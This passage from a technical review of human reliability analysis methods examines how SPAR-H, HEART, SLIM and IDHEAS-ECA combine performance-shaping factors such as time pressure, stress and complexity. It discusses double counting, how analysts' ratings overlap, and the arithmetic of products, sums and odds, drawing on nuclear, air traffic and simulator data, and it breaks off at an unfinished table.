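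The comparison is less favourable to grouping than it looks. The regression was fitted to the same 36 runs used to judge it. The 0.530 is the square root of the share of variation that the regression explains in its own data, which is 28%, and it does not show how well the equation would predict the errors of a seventh crew. SPAR-H's multipliers, by contrast, were fixed in advance. The regression also had the advantage of including workload, the number of secondary tasks and the operators' awareness of the situation, none of which entered the SPAR-H product.

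The correlation of 0.085 is not a fair measure of SPAR-H either. The run with insufficient time involved an inexperienced crew in a complex scenario, so its product is 3 × 5 × 10 = 150, while no other run exceeds 15. That one value accounts for about 93% of the variation in the product. Comparing the logarithms of the products would have reduced its influence. The low correlation shows that the product did not track error rates in this experiment, but not whether double counting was the reason.

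### Air traffic incidents

Air traffic control could provide an independent check, because its incident reports come from another industry and use a different classification system. Edwards (2013), in *Human Performance in Air Traffic Control*, examined 420 reports that European air traffic services submitted between 2003 and 2005. She kept the 272 in which a controller caused or contributed to the incident, and left out those due to trainees, pilots, technical faults or unavoidable weather.

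Edwards counted how often nine factors appeared in reports, alone and together. Workload and poor communications appeared together in 28 reports. Poor situation awareness (a controller's grasp of where aircraft are and what they will do next) appeared with workload in 22 reports and with poor communications in 22. She concludes that several factors co-occur in air traffic control.

Performance-shaping factors do appear together in incident reports, but any two common factors will sometimes do so by chance. Workload was a factor in 66 of the 272 reports, and communications and situation awareness in 89 each. If the three were unrelated, workload would have coincided with each of the other two in 66 × 89 / 272 = 21.6 reports. For situation awareness this is almost exactly what Edwards found, and for communications it is somewhat less. Situation awareness and communications should have coincided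 in 29 reports but did so in 22. Teamwork and situation awareness coincided in 15, against an expected 24. These incidents had several causes, but there is little sign in the counts that the causes cluster, and a few pairs occurred less often than expected by chance.

Edwards notes that because every report concerns an incident, there is no comparison group to show whether a factor contributed or was merely present. Investigators would also produce a negative association if they tended to settle on one main explanation, so the shortfalls may reflect how the reports were written more than how controllers work.

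The incident reports contain almost no information about time pressure, stress and complexity. Stress appeared in 3 of the 272 reports. Time pressure was not among the nine factors, and the breakdown of workload puts overload and high complexity in one category, so it can't be used to find a correlation between them. Edwards suggests that investigators may leave out conditions that are nearly always present, which would explain why stress is so prominent in the research literature she reviewed but so rare in the incident reports.

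A better calculation would compare how often each pair of factors occurs with how often it would occur by chance. *The Use of Odds Ratios to Quantify the Relationship* does something like this for 253 reports of air traffic events in which aircraft came, or nearly came, too close together. It uses odds ratios, which work like the ratio of 29 calculated above, and identifies five pathways between causal factors. This method accounts for common factors coinciding by chance, but the selection problem remains because all 253 reports concern events in which something had gone wrong.

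### Accident databases and recent work

Collections of major accidents have the same gap. *Learning from major accidents to improve system design* (Moura, Beer and colleagues) classified 238 accidents in industries from oil refining to aviation, using 53 factors, and found psychological stress in 7 accidents and excessive demand in 13. Even if all seven accidents involving stress had also involved excessive demand, that would be very few cases from which to estimate a correlation.

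Moura and colleagues also sorted the factors into three broad groups, human, technological and organisational, and emphasised how often the groups appear together. For example, technological and organisational factors were both present in 187 accidents. But technological factors appeared in 196 accidents and organisational factors in 227, so we would expect both in 186.9 accidents by chance alone. The overlap supports their point that major accidents seldom have a single kind of cause, but it doesn't suggest that either kind makes the other more likely.

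The shortage of data gets worse when a method needs data on particular combinations of factors. In *Analysis and estimation of human errors from major accident investigation reports*, Morais, Moura and colleagues (2020) set out to estimate error probabilities from accident reports. They used a Bayesian network, which requires a probability for every combination of the factors that influence an error, and had to find a way to handle combinations for which the data were too sparse to give complete probabilities.

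Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors*, identify ten factors for digital control rooms and arrange them in a causal model. They use correlation analysis and DEMATEL, which starts from judgements of how strongly each factor influences each of the others. Such judgements can suggest the direction of influence between short time and stress, but they cannot replace a count of how often the two occur together.

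Databases of operator training in simulators are a more promising source for that count, because they can record the runs in which crews succeed as well as those in which they fail. To be useful, they would need a measure of stress taken during the run and enough runs in which time was really short. Even then, scenario writers decide how difficult the tasks are and how long crews have for them. A correlation between time and complexity would partly result from those choices, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiment, and might not hold in an operating plant.

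## How analysts' ratings of factors overlap

A correlation between SPAR-H ratings depends on the conditions crews faced and on how analysts sorted those conditions into eight factors. When an analyst reads that a crew hurried, or that nobody opened the procedure, they have to decide which factor the remark belongs to, and SPAR-H's definitions often allow more than one answer.

### One observation, several ratings

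Suppose a crew has enough time to diagnose a fault, but the shift supervisor stands behind the operators and keeps urging them to hurry. The 2005 SPAR-H manual treats time pressure as a form of stress, so an analyst who follows it would rate stress as high, with a multiplier of 2. Laumann and Rasmussen quote a 2006 guide that also applies the available-time factor to crews who feel a need to hurry "regardless of the objective time available". An analyst who follows that guide could rate time as barely adequate, with a multiplier of 10. The SPAR-H manual also lists a supervisor who gets too involved in the details of an event as a failure of work processes, which has a multiplier of 2 for diagnosis.

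The nominal error probability is 0.01. Adjusting it for stress alone or work processes alone gives 0.02, and adjusting it for time alone gives 0.1. Applying all three adjustments multiplies it by 40, which gives 0.4. SPAR-H requires a correction when three or more factors are adverse, which here divides 0.4 by 1 + 0.01 × (40 − 1) = 1.39 and gives about 0.29. Each rating has support in a SPAR-H document, but all three rest on one supervisor's behaviour.

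Procedures cause a different difficulty. Laumann and Rasmussen find it illogical that a missing procedure multiplies the error probability of an action by 50, while an ignored one, which counts as poor work processes, multiplies it by only 5. The operators work without a procedure in both cases. They also object that a crew gets credit for a good diagnostic procedure even if it uses the procedure badly. The effect on a diagnosis is large. A crew that ignores an excellent diagnostic procedure gets 0.5 for the procedure and 2 for poor work processes, and these cancel:

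0.01 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.01

The crew's estimate is the same as if everything were normal. If the procedure had never existed, the estimate would be 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

The two crews may not be equally likely to fail. Operators may ignore a procedure because they know the job well, and they can still use it if they get stuck. But it is hard to believe that this makes them fifty times more reliable.

Some of SPAR-H's boundaries are clear. If a procedure does not match the equipment, the analyst must record the problem under procedures, not ergonomics. Fitness for duty excludes anything related to training, experience or stress. If a task requires many switches between procedures, the analyst must record this under complexity, though Laumann and Rasmussen think it belongs under procedures. For avoiding double counting, the choice of factor matters less than having every analyst record the condition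 under that factor alone. Analysts may forget a rule that seems unnatural, or follow it and then also rate procedures as poor.

Overlap can also come from the data behind a multiplier. SPAR-H's ergonomics multipliers come from THERP. In *The Suitability of the SPAR-H “Ergonomics/HMI” PSF in a Computerized Control Room*, Rasmussen and Laumann (2014) point out that THERP's "man-machine interface" includes written instructions and communication between people, which SPAR-H covers with other factors. The mismatch may have little effect here, because the THERP entries used in SPAR-H are about narrower matters, such as whether a control has a clear label.

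### What correlated ratings can show

Boring provides the best-known figures on how SPAR-H ratings go together. He used SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports that US nuclear plants had submitted to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyses covered 651 subtasks, and he correlated the ratings separately for diagnosis and action. He used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the ratings, so one very large multiplier cannot dominate the result as it did in Park and colleagues' simulator data. These are some of his results:

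| Pair of factors | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time and stress | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Available time and complexity | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Stress and complexity | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Procedures and work processes | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Experience and work processes | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Ergonomics and fitness for duty | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Laumann and Rasmussen suggest that overlapping definitions could explain the high correlation between time and stress. That is possible, and a small invented example shows that the definitions could produce all of it. Suppose that time is short in 20% of subtasks, that something else frightens the crew in 20%, and that the two are unrelated. An analyst rates time as adverse whenever it is short. The same analyst rates stress as adverse if the crew is frightened or if time is short, because time pressure counts as stress. Stress is then adverse in 36% of subtasks,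 both factors are adverse in 20%, and the correlation is

(0.20 − 0.20 × 0.36) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.36 × 0.64) = 0.67

The 0.67 happens to equal Boring's figure for diagnosis. But an analyst who kept the two factors strictly separate would also report 0.67 if short time and fear actually coincided that often.

Comparing diagnosis with action helps a little in judging whether the correlations come from the factors' definitions. SPAR-H defines each factor once for both, although some of the levels differ. Time and complexity have a correlation of 0.38 for action and almost none for diagnosis. A shared definition alone would not explain that difference, so either the situations differed or the analysts treated the two kinds of task differently. The correlation between procedures and work processes is nearly the same for diagnosis and action, which would fit an overlap in definitions, but it could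 also arise because badly run plants write poor procedures. Ergonomics and fitness for duty are also correlated, although their definitions have almost nothing in common.

The lack of detail in some reports may also have raised the correlations. Boring, who presents the figures as an example rather than a definitive account, notes that plants write these reports themselves and need not describe human performance in detail. Because SPAR-H gives a factor a multiplier of 1 when information is lacking, a brief report will produce several 1s, while a thorough one may produce several adverse ratings. This makes unrelated factors look related. The explanation fits the ratings for action, where 26 of the 28 correlations are positive. The effect was probably weaker for diagnosis, where 7 are negative.

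The 651 subtasks also amount to fewer than 651 independent observations, because each report supplied about eight subtasks that shared a plant, an incident and a written account. Boring was concerned that such a large sample would make trivial correlations statistically significant, so he disregarded any of 0.20 or less. This cut-off was sensible, since the threshold for significance would be about 0.22 if each report counted as a single observation.

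An experiment could separate the effect of analysts' definitions from the effect of conditions that occur together. The experimenter would write short descriptions of crews with short or ample time and with or without physical danger, making all four combinations equally common. The two conditions would then be uncorrelated, so any correlation between the ratings would come from the analysts and their definitions. An analyst who counted short time under both factors would produce a correlation of 0.58, and one who kept the two conditions separate would produce a correlation of zero. The experimenter could then repeat the exercise with different definitions to see whether the correlation fell. Measuring how often the conditions coincide in practice would still require observing crews at work.

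### The table of influences

SPAR-H's table of how strongly the factors influence one another is meant to help analysts who suspect double counting. Its grades describe crews in general, so analysts who accept a grade can still disagree about a particular crew. In the worked case of the crew with barely adequate time, three analysts arrived at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 because they disagreed about how much of the crew's stress came from the shortage of time, though all three could accept that time has a high influence on stress.

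A grade such as "high" or "medium to high" also does not translate into a multiplier. The grade describes how readily one condition brings about another, but the analyst needs the conditional multiplier for short time. Short time could have a high influence on stress whether or not it also directly harmed performance.

The table is more useful as a reminder. When an analyst has rated two factors as adverse and the table grades the influence of the first on the second as high, the analyst can write down any evidence for the second factor other than the first. If the only evidence of stress is that time was short, the analyst should drop the stress rating. This requires no number and leaves a record that another analyst can dispute.

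### Where analysts disagree

Rasmussen and Laumann interviewed five analysts as part of Petro-HRA, a Norwegian project to adapt SPAR-H to the petroleum industry. Several said they often disagreed with other analysts about which factors applied to a situation. This is direct testimony that choosing factors causes trouble in practice, but five people's recollections cannot show how often analysts disagree or how much their disagreements change the estimates.

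The analysts also described disagreements that better boundaries between factors would not resolve. One had assessed a control room whose interface was good overall, but one piece of information that mattered to the scenario could have been clearer. He knew that ergonomics was the factor to use, but he had to choose between rating it good, for the room, and poor, for the display. The multipliers are 0.5 and 10, so the estimate for an action is either 0.0005 or 0.01, a twentyfold difference. Others wanted clearer reference points for what counts as a good or bad interface.

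Even the level assigned to available time depends on which guide the analyst uses. The crew in the worked case had exactly as much time as the diagnosis required, which was rated barely adequate. Laumann and Rasmussen reproduce levels from the manual in which barely adequate means two-thirds of the average time required, and nominal means enough time on average. Under those levels, the same crew's time would be nominal, with a multiplier of 1 instead of 10.

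To find out how much each kind of disagreement contributes, several analysts have to assess the same task, as in the US HRA Empirical Study. Nine teams of analysts each applied a method to predict how crews would perform in a simulator, and two of the teams used SPAR-H. The researchers recorded how many crews failed at each action and which factors mainly drove the crews' performance. This design makes it possible to check whether two teams with different estimates chose different factors or rated the same factors differently, and which team was closer to what the crews experienced. However, two SPAR-H teams are too few to show how widely analysts in general would differ. Two teams can also reach the same error probability for different reasons, so comparing only the probabilities would miss some of the disagreement about factors.

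### Narrower definitions

Laumann and Rasmussen propose redefining the factors so that each condition falls under only one of them. They presented the proposals as work in progress for Petro-HRA, and several multipliers had not yet been set.

Time pressure would move to available time. Stress would cover only threat stress, and noise and heat would move to ergonomics or be dropped. The case for dropping noise and heat is strong, since the studies that Rasmussen and Laumann reviewed suggest that neither doubles the chance of error, and 2 is SPAR-H's smallest adverse multiplier. The procedures factor would cover whether procedures exist and whether people use them, with a multiplier of 50 for a missing or ignored procedure. Work processes, which Rasmussen and Laumann consider too vague to rate, would become one factor for attitudes to safety and work and another for teamwork.

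These changes would remove some double counting, but the estimates would not always fall. In the worked case, an analyst who counted both short time and the stress it caused arrived at 0.5. Under the proposal, the analyst would not rate that stress. But Laumann and Rasmussen also raise the multiplier for barely enough time from 10 to 50, so the estimate is still 0.5. Their separate reason for the increase is that SPAR-H's developers skipped a row in THERP's table that gives a failure probability of 0.5 in the first ten minutes after an alarm. Redefining the factors cannot settle whether crews with barely enough time resemble THERP's crews at 10 minutes or at 20.

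If the crew also feared a release of radioactive material, the analyst would apply a multiplier for threat stress. Any value of 2 or more would bring the estimate to 1. The proposal also treats failure as certain whenever the operators' lives are in immediate danger, for example from a fire in the control room. This rule avoids multiplication, but it assumes that no crew in such danger ever completes the task.

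Splitting a factor can create a new overlap. Under the proposal, the supervisor's urging the crew to hurry would no longer count as stress, so one of the three possible ratings disappears. But moderate time pressure has a multiplier of 10, and so does partly poor teamwork, which could include poor leadership. An analyst who applied both would get an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, compared with about 0.29 from all three SPAR-H ratings. Fewer conditions fall under two factors than before, but because the multipliers are larger, each remaining case of double counting raises the estimate more.

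The proposal for fatigue, which would replace fitness for duty, has better evidence. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest a multiplier of 1.3 for a task on a night shift, in line with a meta-analysis by Folkard and Lombardi that found 27.9% more incidents on night shifts than on morning shifts. That analysis included only studies that controlled for other differences between shifts, such as the number of people on duty and their experience. The figure is therefore close to a multiplier conditional on staffing, so an analyst could combine it with a separate rating for absent supervisors without counting their absence twice. But it comes from accident rates and may not apply to the chance of failing at one defined action.

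Rasmussen and Laumann want at least one more level for ergonomics, because the jumps from 1 to 10 to 50 leave analysts little room for intermediate ratings. They recognise that analysts will probably agree less often if they have to distinguish several levels of poor ergonomics.

Laumann and Rasmussen expect clearer definitions to bring analysts' ratings closer together, but they report no test of this. One could test it by giving the same incident descriptions to two groups of analysts, one with SPAR-H's definitions and one with the revised set. The comparison would have to cover the chosen factors as well as the final probabilities, because time, training, attitudes and teamwork all have adverse multipliers of 10 and 50 in the revised set. Two analysts who blamed different factors could therefore report the same probability.

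## Rules for combining factors: products, sums and odds

Clearer definitions would stop analysts from rating some causes twice, but not all of them. How much harm the remaining double counting does depends on the rule that combines the ratings. In the worked case, multipliers of 10 for short time and 5 for stress gave 0.5, where 0.1 would have been right if the first already covered the stress. Suppose the analyst adds the two effects instead. Time then contributes nine times the nominal 0.01 and stress four times, which gives

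0.01 × (1 + 9 + 4) = 0.14

The sum still counts the stress twice, but the estimate is only 40% too high instead of five times too high. The sum isn't a better rule in general, though. If the crew was frightened for some other reason and the effects multiply, 0.5 is correct and the sum gives less than a third of that.

### Full and partial multipliers

The plain product assumes that a factor multiplies the error probability by the same number whatever the levels of the other factors. The result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

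HEART also multiplies, but the analyst can apply part of a multiplier. The method has nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 factors. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, explain that each multiplier is the largest effect to expect from a condition, and that the analyst scales it by the proportion of the condition that applies. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a review funded by the NRC, give the formula as

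human error probability = nominal error probability × [(multiplier 1 − 1) × proportion 1 + 1] × [(multiplier 2 − 1) × proportion 2 + 1] × …

HEART's multiplier for time pressure is about 11, and Bell and Williams recommend raising the one for high emotional stress from 1.3 to 2. If both apply in full, they multiply the error probability by 22. If only half of the time pressure applies, its multiplier falls to (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and with stress still applying in full, the combined multiplier is 6 × 2 = 12.

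An analyst could use the proportion to allow for overlap, for instance by entering 0.5 for stress if half of it seems to come from the shortage of time, but would have no measurement on which to base that judgement.

Baweja and colleagues instead interpret the proportion as the chance that the condition is present at all. Each bracket is then the average multiplier over situations with and without the condition, and multiplying these averages is correct only if the conditions occur independently. In the invented population, where short time and stress were correlated, HEART's formula would give 1.8 for each condition and 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.2 for both, but the true average is 4.8.

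### SLIM's weighted sum

The Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), from the mid-1980s, uses expert ratings instead of a table of multipliers. Experts rate each task on factors such as time pressure, stress and complexity, and give each factor a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The formulas are

index = weight 1 × rating 1 + weight 2 × rating 2 + …

log(human error probability) = *a* × index + *b*

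To find the constants *a* and *b*, the analyst needs at least two tasks whose error probabilities are already known.

SLIM adds factors in the logarithm of the error probability, which amounts to multiplying their effects on the probability itself. It therefore makes the same assumption about combined effects as the plain product, although Baweja and colleagues describe it as an exception among the methods because it adds factors instead of multiplying them. Suppose higher ratings mean better conditions, and two known tasks have indexes of 2 and 8 and error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001. Then *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0. If time pressure has a weight of 0.4 and its rating worsens by 5 points, the index falls by 2 and the error probability rises tenfold, whatever the other ratings are. If stress has a weight of 0.2 and its rating also worsens by 5 points, the error probability rises by a further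 factor of 3.2. Together, the two changes multiply the error probability by 32.

Splitting a factor has different effects in SLIM and SPAR-H. When SPAR-H's developers split one factor into time, stress and complexity, the largest combined multiplier (excluding inadequate time) rose from 5 to 250. Experts using SLIM would have to share the original weight among the three parts, so the largest combined effect would stay the same unless they also changed *a*. In SLIM, the assessor also merges two scales if their ratings are too highly correlated.

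### Sums within IDHEAS-ECA

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, present a newer NRC method that uses both sums and products. It treats three factors as "base" factors: the availability and reliability of information, familiarity with the scenario, and task complexity. Each of these supplies an error probability. Up to 17 other factors are "modifiers" and supply weights. For each way in which the crew's thinking or action could fail, such as not detecting a signal or making a wrong decision, the formula is

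human error probability = [1 − (1 − base 1) × (1 − base 2) × …] × [1 + (weight 1 − 1) + (weight 2 − 1) + …] ÷ recovery factor

The first bracket gives the chance that at least one of several unrelated causes of failure occurs. Base probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 combine to 0.0595, slightly less than their sum because both causes can occur at once. The second bracket adds the modifiers' effects, so weights of 10 and 5 give 14, whereas multiplying them would give 50. The formula then multiplies the two brackets, so a modifier's effect always multiplies that of a base factor but adds to that of another modifier.

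The grouping therefore matters. Baweja and colleagues found no comparable grouping in the other methods they reviewed, and none of the developers they interviewed thought that some factors needed different mathematics from others. Baweja and colleagues conclude that their findings neither support the grouping nor rule it out.

Adding modifiers can also produce a negative probability if a method gives credit for good conditions. SPAR-H's multipliers for an obvious diagnosis and expansive time are 0.1 and 0.01. Used as weights in the second bracket, they give 1 − 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.89. A sum of this kind is safe only for weights of 1 or more.

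### The SPAR-H correction

SPAR-H multiplies, but has a correction that prevents the result from exceeding 1. If *N* is the nominal error probability and *M* the product of all the multipliers, the corrected error probability is

*P* = *N* × *M* / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1)

This looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. The probability of success is

1 − *P* = (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1 − *N* × *M*) / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1) = (1 − *N*) / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1)

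Dividing *P* by 1 − *P* cancels the shared denominator and leaves

*P* / (1 − *P*) = *M* × *N* / (1 − *N*)

The left side is the odds of error after the adjustment, and *N* / (1 − *N*) is the odds before it, so the correction multiplies the odds by *M*. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1 (odds of 99 correspond to a probability of 0.99), so no set of multipliers can push the estimate past 1.

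The rules produce very different error probabilities for a diagnosis with barely adequate time (multiplier 10), extreme stress (5) and high complexity (5). The nominal error probability is 0.01.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 | 2.5 |
| HEART's rule, with half of each condition applying | 0.01 × 5.5 × 3 × 3 | 0.50 |
| SPAR-H correction | 2.5 / (0.01 × 249 + 1) | 0.72 |
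| Sum of effects, as for IDHEAS-ECA modifiers | 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 4 + 4) | 0.18 |

SLIM would give the same 2.5 as the plain product if its weights and constants implied the same three multipliers.

The correction does little to reduce double counting, especially when errors are rare. For an action with a nominal error probability of 0.001 and two multipliers of 5, the product is 0.025 and the corrected figure is 0.0244. If one multiplier should not have been applied, both estimates are about five times too high.

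### A third adverse factor can lower the estimate

Because the correction applies only from the third adverse factor on, an analyst with two uses the plain product. Suppose an inexperienced crew has barely adequate time for a diagnosis. Each factor has a multiplier of 10, so the estimate is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.0, and failure is certain. If the crew is also under high stress, with a multiplier of 2, there are three adverse factors and the correction applies:

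2.0 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67

Adding stress has lowered the estimated chance of failure by a third. Estimates below 1 can fall too. Whenever two adverse factors give a diagnosis an estimate above about 0.5, adding a third with a multiplier of 2 lowers it. At exactly 0.5, as in the original worked case, the third factor raises the estimate only to 0.503.

Baweja and colleagues say analysts can use the correction "if desired", and elsewhere say it applies to more than three factors. If analysts applied it only from the fourth adverse factor, the estimate could drop at that point instead. If the correction is optional, two analysts with identical ratings could report different probabilities.

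Applying the correction every time would remove the drop. The inexperienced crew's estimate would be 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it. But the multipliers would also need revising, because many of them, such as the 10 for time, are ratios of THERP's probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives a probability of only 0.092, and an analyst would have to multiply by 11 to get THERP's 0.1.

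### Interaction depends on the scale

The choice between these rules also determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose crews fail 1% of the time in ordinary conditions, 5% when time is short and 5% when they are under stress. Whether the two conditions interact depends on how often crews fail when they face both, and on how one measures the effects:

| Effects measured as | Calculation | Joint error rate that shows no interaction |
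|---|---|---|
| Ratios of probabilities | 1% × 5 × 5 | 25% |
| Ratios of odds | (1/99) × 5.21 × 5.21 = odds of 0.274 | 21.5% |
| Differences in probability | 1% + 4% + 4% | 9% |

If crews facing both conditions fail 15% of the time, a researcher who uses differences will report that short time and stress make each other worse, while one who uses ratios will report that each dampens the other's effect. Both are correct about the same data, so a report that two factors do or do not interact is hard to interpret unless it gives the scale.

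Multiplying probabilities and multiplying odds give nearly the same result when errors are rare. If all three starting rates were a hundred times smaller, both methods would put the joint rate at about 0.25%, while adding differences would still give a much lower rate, 0.09%. For most actions in a nuclear plant, it therefore hardly matters whether analysts multiply probabilities or odds, but adding instead of multiplying does make a difference. Using odds matters more where failure is common, as it often is in tests of AI models, and logistic models of those tests also use the odds scale.

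Two factors that do not interact as ratios can still interact in absolute terms. With a joint error rate of 25%, short time multiplies errors by 5 for both calm and stressed crews. But giving crews more time prevents 20 failures in every 100 attempts if they are stressed and only 4 if they are calm. A plant manager would want to know this when deciding which crews to help.

### Why most methods multiply

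Baweja and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, asked people who had built or studied these methods why the methods combined factors as they did. Of the nine people they approached, they interviewed eight, who generally acknowledged that the rules had no strong mathematical justification. THERP had multiplied factors, and later methods mostly did the same.

Some interviewees gave further reasons. A SPAR-H developer said that statisticians had supplied the correction formula. The developer of HEART had considered percentages, but people found them hard to understand. The developer also regarded an estimate above 1 mainly as a sign of a serious problem. The interviewee for NARA, a version of HEART for nuclear plants, mentioned a preference for conservative numbers and recalled data in which several factors together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.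 Such data would be evidence against adding, but the review gives no details. The interviewee for SLIM said that in experiments with a range of models, non-linear models had not predicted better than simple linear ones.

HEART's developer also said there was no evidence of "super-additivity", meaning factors whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. This is difficult to reconcile with HEART's formula, which multiplies the factors. When two multipliers are both above 1, their product always exceeds the result of adding their effects. HEART's multipliers for an unfamiliar task and for time pressure are 17 and 11, which give 187 when multiplied but only 27 when their effects are added (1 + 16 + 10). Bell and Williams nevertheless call HEART an "additive factors method". This would be accurate if they meant that the factors' logarithms add, but the developer's remark, taken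 literally, is about ordinary sums.

Adding does not guarantee a valid probability either. Baweja and colleagues tested the IDHEAS-ECA rule by taking the three most severe modifiers for each type of failure and varying the base probabilities, in 3,671 scenarios per type. Their main text puts the share of estimates above 1 at about 1% to nearly 50%, but their table shows a wider range:

| Type of failure | Scenarios with an estimate above 1 | Largest estimate |
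|---|---|---|
| Team coordination | 2.0% | 1.80 |
| Detection | 19.9% | 18.74 |
| Execution | 28.4% | 19.92 |
| Decision making | 80.2% | 26.11 |
| Understanding | 85.9% | 47.96 |

The "nearly 50%" may be a misreading of the largest estimate, 47.96, which is not a percentage. Because every scenario used the worst modifiers available, the figures in the table do not show how often ordinary analyses would exceed 1, but they do show that the rule needs an upper limit.

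Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped transformation that would keep the estimates in the same order and leave a base probability unchanged when no modifier applies. Multiplying the odds would meet both requirements. Baweja and colleagues also want the transformed values to match the severity ratings in the NRC's collection of evidence, which a formula alone cannot ensure.

### Do independent factors call for a sum?

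Baweja and colleagues argue that an additive rule is appropriate if factors are independent, and that a multiplicative rule may be appropriate if they are not. They consider the evidence mixed, because most of the experiments they reviewed suggest additive effects, while almost all the developers believe that factors are interdependent. But the argument uses "independent" in more than one sense, and the conclusion does not follow for every sense.

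The argument fails if independence means that factors neither cause one another nor tend to occur together, because effects can multiply exactly whether or not the factors are correlated, as the invented population showed.

HEART's developer seems to have used "independence" in a different sense, to mean that factors have no greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If independence means that each factor adds the same amount to the error probability whatever the level of the other, then the sum is correct by definition. Independence could equally mean that each factor multiplies the error probability by the same number whatever the level of the other, in which case the product would be correct. SPAR-H treats its factors as independent in this second sense.

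The argument comes closest to being informative when each condition creates a separate way to fail. Suppose crews fail 1% of the time anyway, short time makes them run out of time in 4% of attempts, and a confusing label makes them choose the wrong valve in another 4%. If these causes operate independently, each condition alone gives an error rate of about 5%, and both together give

1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 8.8%

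This is almost the 9% that a sum would give, and it is the reasoning behind the first bracket of the IDHEAS-ECA formula.

The effects of independent factors can also multiply exactly if an error has to get through two stages. Suppose that an operator chooses the wrong valve 10% of the time and that colleagues miss the mistake 10% of the time, so 1% of attempts fail. A confusing label raises the first figure to 50%, and a shortage of staff raises the second to 50%. Either condition alone raises the failure rate fivefold, to 5%, and both together raise it 25-fold, to 25%. Each condition affects only one stage, and their effects multiply because a failure requires both a mistake and a missed check.

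A lack of independence does not make a product appropriate either. HEART's developer mentioned evidence that noise can cancel some of the effect of sleep loss. A tired operator in a noisy room might then make fewer errors than an equally tired one in a quiet room, and no product of two multipliers above 1 can represent that. To choose a rule, an analyst needs to know either how the conditions lead to failure or what the error rates are when the conditions occur together.

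### Interactions in a simulation that multiplies

Calculated error probabilities cannot supply that evidence, because they come from a formula that already sets how the factors combine. In *Simulative Analysis of Performance Shaping Factors Impact on Human Reliability*, Di Pasquale, Miranda and colleagues looked for interactions in SHERPA, a simulator that uses SPAR-H's factors and correction formula. They modelled a worker assembling products by hand and ran all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of nine factors with two levels each. They then tested every pair of factors for interaction using analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in a result among its possible sources.

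Only one of the 36 pairs, experience and procedures, had a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.021). The abstract also names ergonomics, but its interaction with experience was not significant (p = 0.135). Di Pasquale and colleagues conclude that the effect of experience depends on the level of procedures.

The formula alone would produce such an interaction. Suppose an action has a nominal error probability of 0.001, and incomplete procedures multiply the odds of error by 20 and low experience by 3. The error probability is then 0.020 with incomplete procedures, 0.003 with low experience and 0.057 with both. Adding the two separate increases to the nominal probability would give only 0.022. Di Pasquale and colleagues analysed probabilities, so the difference between 0.057 and 0.022 counts as an interaction in their test. In log-odds, the effects add exactly, so the interaction is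 zero.

For the same reason, the other 35 results are not evidence that those pairs act independently on people. The formula creates an interaction in the probabilities for almost every pair, though many of these interactions are small. The test compared each interaction with the leftover variation, most of which came from the other seven factors. Whether an interaction counted as significant therefore depended on which other factors the experimenters chose to vary.

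Experience had an unusually large effect in the simulation, which Di Pasquale and colleagues attribute to the simulator's design. When experience is low, SHERPA applies the multiplier and also raises the nominal error probability, because it no longer classifies the task as routine. Their percentages imply that low experience raised the error probability more than fortyfold, while the combined multiplier rose by only about a quarter. SHERPA therefore counts inexperience twice, unless the developers meant the two adjustments to represent separate effects.

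## What experiments show about combined effects

To choose between multiplying and adding the effects of two conditions, a researcher needs four error rates for the same task: one with neither condition, one with each condition alone, and one with both. Each rule predicts the fourth rate from the first three. Baweja and colleagues found little research that makes this comparison, and it tends to support adding. That support is weaker than it looks because much of the research concerns mild conditions or measures something other than errors.

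### Reviews that favour adding

*Combined Effect of Multiple Performance Shaping Factors on Human Reliability* (Liu and Liu, 2020) and *Insights on human error probability from cognitive experiment literature* (Xing, Chang and Siu, 2015) both review existing studies to test whether the effects of multiple factors combine as a sum or a product. Baweja and colleagues report that the findings seem to favour the sum. Xing and Chang also developed IDHEAS-ECA, which adds the effects of its modifiers, so the 2015 paper is not an independent check on the additive rule.

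Baweja and colleagues also reviewed older work on stressors, including Broadbent (1963) on interactions between stresses, Grether (1970) on combined environmental stress, and Hancock and Pierce (1985) on heat and noise. The results were mixed, but the harm from two stressors together was usually about the sum of their separate effects. Joint effects larger than that sum were very rare, and so were cases in which one stressor offset another, as noise is said to offset sleep loss.

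Heat and noise are a poor test of the two rules because their effects are small. Suppose people make errors 10% of the time in ordinary conditions, and heat and noise each raise this to 13%. With both present, adding the effects predicts an error rate of 16%, and multiplying them predicts 16.9%. An experimenter would need about 13,000 attempts in a hot and noisy room to have an 80% chance of telling these apart at the usual 5% significance level, even if the other three rates were already known exactly. A study of ordinary size would probably find no departure from either rule.

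The other difficulty is that many experiments on stress measure speed or a general performance score, and effects that add on a performance scale do not necessarily add as error probabilities. The same problem applies when Baweja and colleagues argue for summing the effects of such factors. They cite two studies by Mount and colleagues, which found no evidence that ability and conscientiousness interact in their effect on job performance.

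An invented example with a deadline shows why. A crew has 90 seconds to complete a task. Completion times are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. A confusing display adds 10 seconds to the mean, as does a missing colleague, and the two together add exactly 20.

| Conditions | Average time | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|
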